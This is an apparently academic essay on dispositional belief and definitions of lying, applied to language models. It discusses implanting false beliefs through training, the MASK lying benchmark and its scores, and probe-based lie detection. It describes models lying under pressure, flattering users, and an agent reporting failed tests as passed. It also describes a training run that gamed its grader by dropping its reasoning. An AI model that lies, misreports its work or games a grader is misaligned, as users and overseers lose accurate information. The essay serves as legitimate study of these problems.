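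The claims held up less well when users disputed them. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that reliable sources disagreed, and finally said authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model still held to the claim in 0.6 per cent of conversations and the model trained with the new method in 47 per cent. Models trained on documents about that one claim did so more often. The new method's model came close to these models on questions about consequences and on rough estimates, but it mentioned the prompt far more often in practical tasks.

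The method also worked less well in a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90 per cent of the claims after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases. It usually followed the tag openly. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary document training implants claims at least as strongly in larger models as in smaller ones, so larger models seem to cause difficulty specifically for claims that arrive in a prompt. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that more capable models may be better at noticing that a claim in the tag conflicts with what they know.

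I doubt that mentioning a source should always count against belief. A person who says "according to the timetable, the train leaves at nine" usually believes it leaves at nine. Models that mention the tag may be citing it as evidence, or they may be accepting the claim only for the conversation, as a barrister accepts that her client is innocent. A more informative test would be whether the same models drop the claim when something depends on it.

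Training on single claims also made models more likely to treat invented things as real, a side effect that Sutradhar and Roger's method reduced. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River". On average, the original model gave the invented things a 0.008 probability of being real, while models trained on one false claim gave them 0.343. The model that read claims from its prompt gave them 0.116. A model can therefore acquire the dispositions that go with a particular false belief and also lose some of its ability to recognise fiction, which doesn't usually happen to a person who is wrong about cakes.

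### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to try to stop their models from mentioning the prompt. A language model graded each reply, including the reasoning, and gave a reward of 1 if the trained model acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. The training raised the belief rate and increased the share of conversations in which the model stood by the claim from 47 to 55 per cent.

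They warn that these improvements are hard to interpret because they trained directly against the measure they used to detect belief. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. In one failed run, the belief rate reached 1.0 because the model had stopped writing almost any reasoning, which left the judge very little text to check for mentions of the prompt.

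This warning matters even to a dispositionalist, for whom training a model to behave in the right ways may seem the same as training it to believe. An experimenter can test only a sample of the dispositions that make up a belief. She relies on the others resembling the sample, and training on the sample makes this less likely. A pupil who has practised the exact questions on an exam may get full marks without knowing much else about the subject. Sutradhar and Roger reduced the problem by training on questions about the claims and testing on different tasks, but they still don't think that a high belief rate establishes a deep belief.

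They therefore also examined the models' internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which translates the activity at an intermediate stage into the words it makes more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words were ones like "false" or "mistaken". Just after reading a false claim in the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, against 0.01 for a true claim. The trained model averaged 0.01 for both.

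This suggests that the trained model did not internally represent the claim as false, but the lens has limitations. Training also reduced the readings for false statements *outside* the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so part of the change may be a weaker general tendency to represent false statements as false. The readings also predicted behaviour only after the reinforcement learning, when models were less likely to stand by claims with higher readings.

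### Which measures a dispositionalist should count

Answers to direct questions are the weakest evidence of belief, because a model that was prompted to assert a claim, is pretending to believe it, or was trained on paraphrases of it can answer as a believer would. Tests of whether the model uses the claim are better evidence because they measure its dispositions to reason and act on it, ideally in situations unlike those in the training documents. A dispositionalist should give these tests the most weight.

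She should also count how well the model defends the claim, but a higher score is not always better. Under Schwitzgebel's stability condition, a model should stand by its answer when a user merely contradicts it, but should reconsider when a search returns a detailed and credible account of what happened. The prompt "You were just finetuned on something false" is a difficult case because it is true, and a sensible believer would take some notice of it. A model that ignores it completely may be showing stubbornness rather than deep belief.

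She would also want to see the answers that Slocum and colleagues discarded because the judge couldn't tell whether they fitted the claim or the truth. Discarding them is reasonable if the aim is to compare methods, but an in-between believer might give such answers. If 40 of a model's 100 answers fit the claim, 10 fit the truth and 50 are ambiguous, its score is 80 per cent, although only 40 of the 100 answers clearly fitted the claim.

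For a dispositionalist, a model's internal representation of a claim is evidence of belief, not part of it. Ordinary truths, such as Paris being the capital of France, usually come with a wide range of dispositions. If a model represents an implanted claim in the same way, we have some reason to expect the same range, including dispositions nobody has tested. When that expectation fails, as it did for the prompted claims that the probe classified as true, a dispositionalist goes by what the model does. If a model used and defended a claim in every situation, a probe that could still distinguish the claim from ordinary truths would show only that the model had learned it in an unusual way. Schwitzgebel's alien is a more extreme case, because it loathes plaid dungarees without having anything like a human brain.

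A representationalist can object that a model might be trained to act as if a claim were true without believing it, which is one reason Slocum and colleagues give for using probes. A dispositionalist will ask under what circumstances the model would stop acting this way. If it would stop when somebody might get hurt, or when it thinks nobody is watching, then it lacks some of a believer's dispositions, and a probe may help to reveal this before anyone finds a behavioral test that does. If it would never stop under any circumstances, the dispositionalist sees no difference between acting this way and believing the claim, apart from whatever conscious experience adds.

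The cake claim shows how her verdict depends on the combination of dispositions:

| Profile | What the model does | Verdict on "cakes bake at 450°F" |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts and infers | Says 450°F, and its oven code and budget estimates fit 450°F | Believes* it, if the pattern lasts when nobody offers contrary evidence |
| Asserts only | Says 450°F, but its code and estimates fit 350°F | In between at best, and closer to not believing* it |
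| Infers only | Says 350°F, but its code and estimates fit 450°F | In between, unless something excuses the denial |
| Neither | Says 350°F, and its code and estimates fit 350°F | Doesn't believe* it |

The third profile needs the most care, because a model can have a reason to deny what it reasons from, as stingy Joe had for denying that there was beer in his fridge. If a system prompt told the model to keep the bakery's methods secret, its denial would be excused in the same way, and it could still believe* that cakes bake at 450°F. Without such a reason, it would resemble Juliet. Neither study tested a clear example. The gravity model comes closest, but it denied the inverse-cube law only when asked to look for mistakes. A developer could probably produce a clearer example by implanting the cake claim with varied documents and then rewarding the model for saying 350°F. Direct questions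 would no longer reveal the implanted claim, but the code the model writes for an oven might.

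## Lying by speakers who only partly believe

If a baker told a rival that cakes bake at 350°F and then set her own oven to 450°F, we would probably say she had lied, because we would assume she believed the higher figure. If her dispositions were as mixed as Juliet's, it would be harder to say whether she had lied, because philosophers define lying by what the speaker believes.

### Speakers with no view

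On the standard definition, someone lies if she asserts something she believes to be false. A version that goes back to Augustine adds that she must intend her hearer to believe it. Many philosophers have dropped this requirement because of bald-faced lies, which people tell without expecting anyone to believe them. For example, a child with icing on his chin may insist he hasn't touched the cake, although he can see that nobody believes him.

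The belief requirement separates lying from misleading. *Lying as a scalar phenomenon* (Marsili 2014) retells a story about Saint Athanasius, whose pursuers met him on the Nile, failed to recognise him and asked whether Athanasius was nearby. He answered that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on. He misled them without lying, because he believed what he said.

The philosopher Thomas Carson has offered a weaker condition, on which a liar need only assert something that she doesn't believe to be true. The two conditions give different results for someone who has no view. In Marsili's example, a politician called Nick doesn't know what "LGBT" stands for but tells a journalist that LGBT rights are of central importance to his party. Nick lies by Carson's condition because he doesn't believe that this is true, but he doesn't lie by the standard definition because he doesn't believe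 that it is false either. *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence* (Benton 2018) calls it insincere to assert what one doesn't believe, and keeps the word "lying" for asserting what one believes to be false.

Nick's answer is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech made without concern for whether it is true. A liar needs an opinion about the truth in order to say something else. Nick only wants to sound well informed, and he would have given the same answer whatever his party's policy was. Marsili thinks Nick clearly isn't lying, and rejects Carson's weaker condition for that reason. Carson knew about such cases but saw no decisive reason to prefer either condition.

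### Speaking while unsure

Other speakers have a view but not a firm one. In one example, Erwin asks whether his cat is dead. Niels has a credence of 0.6 that it is but, knowing how much Erwin loves it, says no. Marsili counts this as a lie. Under the standard definition it isn't one if 0.6 is too low for Niels to believe that the cat is dead. Under Marsili's replacement, the comparative insincerity condition, someone lies if she genuinely asserts a proposition and believes it more likely to be false than true. That means having a credence below 0.5 in the proposition, though Marsili doubts that people notice any exact boundary.

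*Lying, risk and accuracy* (Krauss 2017) begins instead with what makes liars blameworthy. People need accurate credences to get what they want, and a liar expects to make someone else's less accurate. Krauss compares the belief requirement to a law that defines theft as taking at least $100 worth of someone's property. The law would exclude a person who takes $40, though that person has done the same kind of wrong. Krauss proposes replacing the belief requirement with the *worse-off requirement*, on which someone lies only if she expects that a hearer who trusts her will end up with a less accurate credence in what she asserts. She measures the hearer's accuracy by her own credence, because she thinks it is the best one to have.

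Jung's *Gradual Lies* (2026) treats lying as a matter of degree. Phrases like "I swear" strengthen an assertion and phrases like "I think" weaken it, and Jung defines the degree of a lie as the strength of the assertion minus the speaker's degree of belief. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020) keep Marsili's condition but distinguish lies by how sure the speaker is that her statement is false. They call it a medium lie if she is more than 60 but less than 90 per cent sure, and admit that these boundaries are arbitrary.

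Suppose that Mara tells her neighbour flatly that the pharmacy is open on Sundays. His credence was 0.5 and will rise to 0.9 if he trusts her. Her own credence could be 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3. To apply Krauss's requirement we need a measure of inaccuracy, and a common one squares the distance between a credence and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If Mara's credence is *c* and her neighbour's is *h*, she expects his inaccuracy to be

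*c*(1 − *h*)² + (1 − *c*)*h*²

When *c* is 0.6, this is 0.25 before she speaks and 0.33 afterwards, so she expects to harm him by 0.08. When *c* is 0.9, it falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so she expects to help him. The table also assumes that belief requires a credence of at least 0.8 and that a flat assertion has a strength of 1 on Jung's scale.

| Account | Mara's credence is 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
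| Standard: she believes it is false | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Carson's weaker condition: she doesn't believe it is true | Not a lie | Lie | Lie |
| Marsili: she thinks it more likely false than true | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie |
| Krauss: she expects her neighbour to be worse off | Requirement not met (−0.16) | Met (0.08) | Met (0.32) |
| Jung: strength of assertion minus belief | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
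| Trpin and colleagues | Partial truth-telling | Partial truth-telling | Medium lie |

The standard definition does badly when Mara's credence that the pharmacy is open is 0.3, because she is saying something she thinks is probably false. Its defenders could lower the threshold for belief to 0.7, and Mara would then believe that the pharmacy is shut.

The dispute is mainly about the case where Mara's credence is 0.6. Krauss thinks she does the same kind of wrong as a liar, because she makes her neighbour far more confident than she is. With these numbers, she meets the requirement whenever her credence is below 0.7, but that cut-off would change if the neighbour were more trusting or had started with a different opinion.

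Benton objects that some lies don't meet Krauss's requirement. Suppose Mara is certain the pharmacy is shut but tells a neighbour it is open, which he is already certain of. He can't become any less accurate, so she doesn't meet the requirement, although she is plainly lying. If he had been only 90 per cent sure, she would have met it. Benton also describes a speaker and a hearer who both have a credence of 0.8 in some claim. If the speaker asserts it and expects the hearer to become slightly more confident, then on Krauss's account she is blameworthy in the same way as a liar, though she is trying to tell the truth.

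Jung's objection that the requirement excludes bald-faced lies is weaker. Krauss worded the requirement in terms of what would happen if the hearer trusted the speaker, to allow for lies that nobody believes.

Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, replies that a definition should first fit the statements we call lies. If it leaves some of them out, it can't have found what is wrong with all of them. Marsili blames all liars for breaking a norm of sincerity, some more seriously than others, and most of them also for trying to deceive, which is worse the more they expect to mislead their hearer. This seems to describe Mara fairly at 0.6. She overstates her case and leaves her neighbour too confident, but she is telling him what she thinks is more likely true than false.

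### How sure the speaker sounds

In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili compares how confident a speaker is with how confident their words make them sound. In one example, a political leader named George has a credence of 0.75 that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If he says "Certainly Iraq has weapons of mass destruction", his words express a credence of 1. If he says "Perhaps", they express about 0.5. Both differ from his actual credence by 0.25, but "certainly" seems more insincere. Marsili explains this by saying that such words also change how firmly a speaker commits to the claim, and that misrepresenting one's confidence is worse when the commitment is firmer.

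A very weak commitment may not amount to an assertion. Suppose Pablo is certain it isn't raining in Madrid but tells Carmen that maybe it is. Marsili thinks Pablo misleads her without lying, because he only puts forward a hypothesis. If Pablo instead has no idea about the weather and says it is definitely raining, he is guessing or bullshitting. On this view, a lie needs enough insincerity and enough commitment, and extra insincerity can't make up for a lack of commitment.

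Jung's subtraction allows this kind of compensation. If "maybe" has a strength of 0.5, Pablo's remark to Carmen is a lie of degree 0.5, and Mara's flat statement with a credence of 0.6 is a lie of degree 0.4. Pablo was probably more deceptive than Mara, but it is odd to say that he lied more when he hardly asserted anything. Marsili avoids this by holding that sincerity comes in degrees but lying doesn't, so one lie can be less sincere than another without being more of a lie.

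### What repeated half-lies do to a listener

Trpin and colleagues used a computer simulation to study the damage that lies do when the same person keeps talking to the same listener. A magician chooses one of eleven coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and flips it 500 times. Before each flip he tells the player how it will land. She then sees the result and revises her opinion about which coin he is using. Her trust in him follows a simple rule:

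trust = (true predictions + 1) / (all predictions + 2)

Her trust in him starts at 0.5, where she ignores what he says. After three correct predictions it is 0.8, and if the next seven are wrong it falls to 0.33. When her trust is above 0.5, she treats his saying something as evidence that it is true, and when it is below 0.5, as evidence that it is false.

The most damaging magician always names the less likely side. If the coin always lands heads, the player soon learns to believe the opposite of what he says, and if the coin is fair, she learns to ignore him. He does the most harm with coins that land on one side 70 or 80 per cent of the time, because he is often wrong but right often enough to confuse her. Medium lies are therefore worse for her than outright lies, even in versions where she begins by trusting him. If he lies in fewer than about 80 per cent of rounds, the type of lie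 matters much less.

A magician who always named the *more* likely side of such a coin misled her almost as much, so we can't tell from the damage which speaker is lying. Trpin and colleagues conclude that people should flatly assert only what they are highly confident of, which supports part of Krauss's complaint about Mara.

The simulation is a less reliable guide to human listeners. The magician says "tails" in every round, but the player counts each repetition as new evidence, which pushes her towards overestimating the coin's bias. A person would notice that he never says anything else. Trpin and colleagues offer their result as a hypothesis for experiments to test. They point out that their player learns immediately whether each prediction was true, whereas people often find out much later or never.

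### Whether Juliet lies

These accounts all assume that the speaker has a settled belief or a single credence, and Juliet has neither on the question of racial equality. When she tells a colleague that the races are equally intelligent, whether she is lying by the standard definition depends on what she believes. If Gendler and Zimmerman are right that she believes what she says, she is sincere. If Hunter is right that she believes what her reactions suggest, she is lying, because she is asserting something she believes to be false. If Schwitzgebel is right that she is in between, she is not lying by the standard definition, but she comes close to lying by Carson's weaker condition.

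Juliet does not seem to be lying, since she says what she concluded from the evidence. Marsili suggests that a liar must knowingly meet the insincerity condition, so Juliet would not be lying if she were unaware of her reactions. But even if she knows all about them, her statement still doesn't seem to be a lie, apparently because she judges the claim to be true as she makes it. Schwitzgebel uses "sincere" in this way when he says that a person can reach a completely sincere judgement that fails to change the rest of her dispositions.

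If sincerity depends on present judgement, it is too easy to be sincere. Juliet counts as sincere when she says that she regards all her students as equally able, but a Black student who hears her will expect fair marks, which she may not give. We could instead call her sincere only if her whole dispositional profile fits her words. That matches one reason we listen to other people, which is to find out what they will do. But it would also make the man on the skywalk insincere when he says, trembling, that the glass will hold, and Ben insincere when he says that the bridge is closed.

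We could also reasonably say that sincerity comes in degrees, so that Juliet is more sincere than a hypocrite and less sincere than someone whose reactions match her words. But Marsili's way of measuring sincerity won't work here, because Juliet's mismatch isn't between two levels of confidence. How serious the mismatch is depends on which of her dispositions the listener is relying on. Her colleague wants to know where she stands in a debate, and she has told him accurately.

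It seems best to use Juliet's present judgement to decide whether she lied and her whole dispositional profile to decide whether she misled anyone. If she knows about her bias and reassures the student anyway, hoping the student won't find out about it, she resembles Athanasius, who deliberately misled his pursuers by saying something he believed.

Juliet takes a greater risk of lying if she says "I *believe* that the races are equal", because this is a claim about her. On Schwitzgebel's theory, it is neither quite true nor quite false. Marsili's 2014 paper describes a similar case, in which Mickey tells Daisy that Donald isn't bald, although he knows that Donald has very little hair left. Mickey has no doubt about how much hair Donald has, but his statement is only slightly true, and Marsili calls it a fuzzy lie. If Juliet knows her own reactions well and still says without qualification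 that she believes in equality, she may be telling a mild lie of this kind, even though "the races are equal" would not have been a lie.

### Creeds, promises and mistakes

Antonio, who is sure about God in church and regards religion as metaphorical elsewhere, isn't lying when he recites a creed during a service, because he judges it to be true as he speaks. If he recites it at a choir rehearsal, in the frame of mind he has in debates, and is asserting that God exists, he is saying something he judges to be false at that moment. But he may be reciting the words without asserting them, as an actor does, or he may mean them metaphorically. If the creed begins "I believe", he may also be making a claim about himself, which would be only partly true, like Juliet's.

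Antonio may also be promising to live as a believer. Marsili, in *Lying by promising*, argues that someone who promises to do something can also be asserting that she will do it, so a promise can be a lie. A promise can also be insincere even if the speaker believes that she will do what she says, as when she intends to break her word but expects others to force her to keep it. Antonio may instead intend to live up to the creed but doubt that he can. His intention is then sincere, but if he thinks he will probably fail, he is also asserting something he thinks is probably false. If he fails later without having expected to, he has broken his promise but hasn't lied.

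Some false statements by in-between believers are just mistakes. If Ben tells his wife that the dry cleaner's is out of his way, he has forgotten his new route, and he will take it back as soon as she mentions the bridge. When Geraldine tells her husband that their son doesn't smoke marijuana, she may not take it back even if he reminds her of the boy's bloodshot eyes. She may explain them away, because she has a reason not to face what they show. If she has deceived herself, she isn't lying to her husband, but she isn't making an honest mistake like Ben's either.

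A liar's reply to a reminder doesn't reveal her real reaction, since she can fake surprise like Ben's or make excuses like Geraldine's. She knew about the evidence when she spoke, and that is more likely to show in what she does when she thinks her husband isn't watching, such as searching their son's room. Bullshitters like Nick react differently. If the journalist told him what "LGBT" stands for and then quoted his party's manifesto against him, he would probably look for something else to say that sounded good.

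## Lying or unstable assertion in language models

When a language model says something false, it may resemble a liar, whose other behaviour still fits the truth, or it may resemble Nick, who would have said whatever sounded good. Suppose a drug company uses a system prompt to instruct its chatbot to promote ibuprofen. A customer with a stomach ulcer asks whether the drug is safe for her, and the chatbot says yes. Without this prompt, the same model warns ulcer patients not to take ibuprofen. Did the chatbot lie to her?

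### Whether dispositionalism leaves room for lying

Denying a claim can be part of the pattern of dispositions that makes up believing it, even though someone who denies a claim seems to lack one of those dispositions. Someone who believes that ibuprofen is dangerous for ulcer patients, but wants one to buy it anyway, will tend to say that it is safe. Someone who believed it was safe and wanted to mislead the patient would say that it was dangerous. So the tendency to deny a claim when trying to mislead somebody about it helps distinguish believers from non-believers. If a chatbot tells a customer with an ulcer that ibuprofen is safe, and its other dispositions fit the belief that the drug is dangerous for the customer, then its denial fits that belief too. The chatbot has asserted something it believes* to be false, which is a lie by the standard definition.

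The argument against calling this a lie starts from the same theory. A lie contradicts what the speaker believes. If the model's other answers about ibuprofen change with the wording of the question, a dispositionalist will say that it has no belief for the false statement to contradict. Telling the customer that the drug is safe is then another unstable assertion.

These arguments don't conflict, because they are about models with different profiles, but both have premises open to question. The argument for lying assumes that the chatbot has something like a wish to mislead. It may instead have treated "promote ibuprofen" as a request for sales copy and written what such copy usually says. An experimenter could reverse the incentive by having the model work for a rival company that sells paracetamol. If it then told healthy customers that a single ibuprofen tablet would make their stomachs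 bleed, it would be departing from the truth in whichever direction suited the seller, which would be better evidence of an aim to mislead than the sales talk alone.

The same argument assumes that the steady dispositions and the false statement belong to one speaker. The warnings come from other conversations, so they count as evidence of the belief only if what holds the belief is the trained model. If it is the single conversation, the experimenter has to look for the belief in copies of that conversation.

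The excuse also has to be narrow, like Joe's excuse for denying that he had beer. If a model denied the danger of ibuprofen in response to half of users' ordinary prompts, it would be hard to call the denials exceptions.

The argument that a model with no settled view isn't lying relies on the standard definition of lying. Carson's weaker condition allows a speaker with no view to lie, but it would also make every confident wrong guess a lie. A better reply is that a model can have no settled view on a question and still have one about its own evidence. Suppose a model says that it looked up a clinical trial and that ibuprofen harmed 3 per cent of the ulcer patients. If it gives a different figure each time, it isn't lying about the figure. But if it consistently admits in copies of the same conversation that it looked nothing up, it may be lying about having looked.

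### What separates a lie from a wobble

We can find four signs of a lie by ruling out other explanations for a false statement. The speaker may not know the answer, so we should check that she answers consistently in neutral settings. The statement may have been produced by chance, so we should check that it appears under an identifiable pressure and becomes rarer when the pressure is gone. The speaker may have changed her mind, so we should check that she still reasons or acts from the true claim when she isn't trying to mislead anyone.

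The remaining sign is that the speaker keeps her false story consistent, because someone who wants to be believed has to remember what she said and avoid contradicting it in front of the same person. Consistency is evidence of an aim to deceive, but a lie requires neither. The child with icing on his chin lies without hoping to be believed, and a clumsy liar contradicts herself.

An invented fact, often called a hallucination, usually lacks the first of these signs. A model asked for the birthday of an obscure chemist may give a different date each time, and nobody has given it a reason to mislead. It is closer to Nick than to a liar. But some inventions are consistent. If the model always gives the same wrong date and works out the chemist's age from it, it is sincerely mistaken, like a model in which training has implanted a false belief.

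A model that flatters a user by agreeing is responding to pressure from the user's confidence. If it agrees that cobalt has atomic number 28 but still calculates with 27, the correct number, we could call its agreement a polite lie. If it calculates with 28, the agreement is sincere while it lasts. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, separately from lying, which it defines as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". By that definition, some sycophantic answers are also lies.

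A model playing a role usually asserts nothing, because the user asked for the performance. But a user may not know that the model is playing one. Suppose a company's system prompt tells a model to be Sam, a human employee, and a customer sincerely asks whether Sam is a person. The model says yes, though in neutral settings it consistently says it is an AI. The model has lied if the relevant beliefs are its own, but if they belong to the character, Sam may believe what he says, and the company is deceiving the customer.

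A false report of finished work is the easiest of the four to investigate, because a single conversation contains both the evidence and the claim. For example, an agent might run tests on its code, see two fail, and tell the user that everything passed. If it later avoids the broken function, it is still acting on the failed tests, so its report looks like a lie. If it builds on that function as though it worked, it has probably lost track of the result.

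### How MASK measures lying

In March 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published MASK, a benchmark that measures lying separately from ignorance. Many earlier honesty tests only checked whether answers were right, so a knowledgeable model could score well even if it was prone to deception. MASK compares a model's statements under pressure with those it makes without pressure.

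Scale Labs' *MASK* has 1,500 examples, each about a claim with a known answer. To find the model's belief about the claim, the tester asks a direct question three times, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the three answers agree, she asks two related questions once each. If all five answers are consistent, the model counts as having a belief. Otherwise it counts as having none, and nothing it says about the claim under pressure counts as a lie. *MASK* therefore accepts the argument that a speaker whose answers are unstable has no belief to lie about.

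People wrote the prompts that apply the pressure. Some put the model in a job where the truth is unwelcome, request a statistic that supports a case, or press the model to stand by a falsehood it has already told. Others request disinformation or the continuation of a draft that contains falsehoods. In 27 per cent of the 500 examples the designers keep private, the system prompt gives the model a fact and encourages it to give the user a different story. In those cases, the tester skips the questions and assumes the model believes the fact in the prompt.

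Another language model judges which answer the reply gives. The reply counts as a lie if that answer differs from the tested model's belief, and as honest if it matches. Evasive replies and cases without a belief go into a third group. The table gives some of the designers' original results, as percentages of examples.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Lie in at least one of ten attempts |
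|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 63.0 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 35.8 |

Larger models passed the consistency checks more often and knew more of the answers, but they didn't lie less. The tiny Llama model seems the most honest of the four if we look only at lies, but it seldom had both a belief and a clear reply to compare. When it did, it lied in 49 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for GPT-4o and 36 per cent for Claude. When the designers left out examples where a model had no belief, lying still rose with the computing power used in training, though less strongly. The trend disappeared when a lie in any of ten attempts was enough to count.

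The last column also shows how consistently the models lied. If the single attempts are typical, GPT-4o lied in about 70 per cent of its attempts on the examples where it lied at all, Grok 2 in nearly 90 per cent, and the tiny Llama in about 37 per cent. The Llama's false answers look more like unstable assertion, while Grok 2 seems to have had a definite tendency to say something false under those prompts.

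### Whether MASK finds beliefs

The five questions rule out most guessing. A model that answered yes or no at random would give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases. If its two related answers were also random, both would fit in a quarter of those cases, so it would pass the whole test about 6 per cent of the time. A model with a weak tendency towards one answer would do better. The erratic model from the cobalt example, which says yes 70 per cent of the time, would give three matching answers 37 per cent of the time.

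MASK's three direct questions are worded identically, so they can't show whether an answer depends on the wording. The related questions test inference a little. MASK doesn't test whether the model uses the claim in other tasks, acts on it, or stands by it when someone disputes it in an otherwise neutral conversation, all of which Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* would require. This hardly matters for claims about woolly mammoths, since models usually answer consistently about common knowledge, but five answers are thin evidence that a model believes an obscure statistic. MASK is more accurately described as measuring how often a model contradicts its own neutral answers.

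The designers' follow-up test supplies some of the missing evidence. After GPT-4o had replied under pressure, they removed the pressure, for example by releasing it from its persona, and asked about its previous reply. Its account of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's classification 83.6 per cent of the time. A habit of apologising can't fully explain this agreement, because a model that always confessed would have been wrong about its honest replies. The result also suggests that the model could still give the true answer in the same conversation where it had made the false statement. But GPT-4o may have judged its earlier reply afresh instead of remembering that it had known the reply was false.

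A more serious problem is that some of the "lies" may not be assertions. Requests to continue a draft make up about a fifth of the private examples, and requests for disinformation about an eighth. A ghostwriter who drafts a false article for a client helps to deceive its readers, but she hasn't told the client anything false. The designers excluded prompts with obviously fictional settings, which removes the clearest cases of play, but a model can still write what it is told to write without asserting it. When they added a system prompt telling two older Llama models to be honest, honesty scores rose by about 12 and 9 per cent, so instructions in the prompt affect the scores.

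### Later scores

Scores have risen considerably since the first tests. Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard reports an honesty score, the percentage of examples in which a model did not lie. As of September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 when it reasoned before answering, while GPT-4o scored 60 and Mistral Medium 3 scored 43. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72 to 82. The score also counts cases in which a model evades the question or has no clear belief, which Scale Labs puts at roughly 25 to 35 per cent.

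*Smarter Models Lie Less* argues from the leaderboard that more capable models are more honest, which contradicts the designers' original finding. It also raises the possibility that clever models recognise staged scenarios and pretend to be honest in them. Capability is clearly not enough to make a model honest. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent in 2025, above the company's own limit of 50 per cent. xAI replied that it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. Later that year, it said that honesty training had reduced lying in Grok 4.1.

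The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's project, covers seven models released after the original paper. Most continued the old pattern of greater accuracy without greater honesty, but two were much more honest than the trend predicted. The preview doesn't include their names or scores. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which describe 2026 models from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), use an altered version of the test called MASK-Rectified, so their results aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores.

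### Whether models have a liar's motive

Some researchers argued in 2026 that models often behave dishonestly without the coherent motive of a dishonest person. Models exaggerate what they have done and claim too early to have finished. When a user catches them, they act embarrassed, then seem to forget and do it again. They seldom keep a false story going, whereas a person would be more likely to cover up or become defensive.

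This observation fits much everyday experience, but the contrast with people is partly due to memory, since someone who forgot every conversation would also repeat an offence she had apologised for. An apology is weak evidence that the model knew better, because a model that gives way to any accusation will apologise when it has done nothing wrong.

The researchers also asked what kind of training would make a model generally dishonest. They had Qwen 2.5 32B read 400 blog posts, reason about each author's gender and commit to an answer. It was wrong 29 per cent of the time. They then trained some copies on its wrong answers and others on its right ones. In another comparison, they took the 284 correct answers and reversed only the final word, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Training on false answers generally had the same effect as training on true ones. For example, it made no difference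 to how often the copies evaded questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, or repeated the official line.

The researchers then chose 34 persuasive but false answers. For 74 per cent of them, a probe could recover the author's true gender from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. Training on these answers made the model somewhat more likely to repeat the official Chinese line, but didn't change its results on MASK.

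The experiment gives some reason to think that training on falsehoods isn't enough to produce a liar, but it is weaker evidence about training on lies. The model had no reason to mislead anyone about a blogger, and its neutral answers were often wrong, so it may have had no settled view to contradict. The probe doesn't resolve this, because it covered only 34 cases and guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also tried telling the model that it was a deceiver who knew the truth, but the effect had no consistent direction. They cite emergent misalignment as evidence that narrow training can produce a broadly deceptive character.

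They suggest that general deception may require a stable role, lasting private information, and repeated success at hiding that information. This seems plausible on a dispositionalist view too. A model that starts every conversation afresh can keep a story consistent only within a single conversation. An agent with a memory file could do so for months, and the file would show whether it was also keeping track of the truth.

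### Misleading without saying anything false

A speaker can also deceive people while saying only what she believes, as Athanasius did. Berger (2026) gives a courtroom example in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. A lawyer asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston truthfully answered that his company had once had one in Zurich, leaving the lawyer to conclude wrongly that he himself had not. MASK isn't designed to catch this. *The MASK Benchmark* acknowledges that the test counts lies of omission as evasion, which doesn't lower a model's honesty score.

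Berger tested whether three small models could mislead without saying anything false. He wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading answer that wasn't false. For a question about what hippos eat, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. He told the models to deceive without lying and to choose one of the three answers. Random choice would pick the misleading answer about 32 times. Google's Gemma 2 9B picked it 50 times, and 74 times after seeing two worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B picked it 34 times without the examples and 67 times with them. Mistral 7B never did better than chance.

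He then trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and used them as lie detectors. They flagged about 80 per cent of the false answers, but only 47 to 57 per cent of the misleading ones. When he placed the statements in short dialogues in both training and testing, the probes flagged 64 to 83 per cent of the misleading answers and fewer of the honest ones.

The probes' partial success is odd because the misleading statements were not false. A perfect truth detector would have flagged none of them, yet the probes flagged them far more often than honest answers. The probes may respond partly to whether a statement fits the question, or to how typical it is. It is also unclear, as Berger accepts, whether the models were deceiving anyone. The models may have followed cues to pick an option from a list, or played along with a fictional task, and their internal representations may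 not be beliefs.

He also mentions a definition of deception that doesn't require the deceiver to have beliefs. A system deceives in this sense if its behaviour causes false beliefs in others and occurs because those false beliefs serve its goals. A chatbot with no settled view on ibuprofen could meet this definition if training had rewarded it for saying whatever persuaded customers to buy. It would then have deceived the woman with the ulcer without lying to her, so on this definition a model can deceive even if its beliefs are too unstable for it to lie.

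### Whether models understand that assertion vouches for belief

Listeners rely on the rule that people believe what they assert, and lying abuses it. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that the speaker represents herself as believing the first half by asserting it, then denies believing it.

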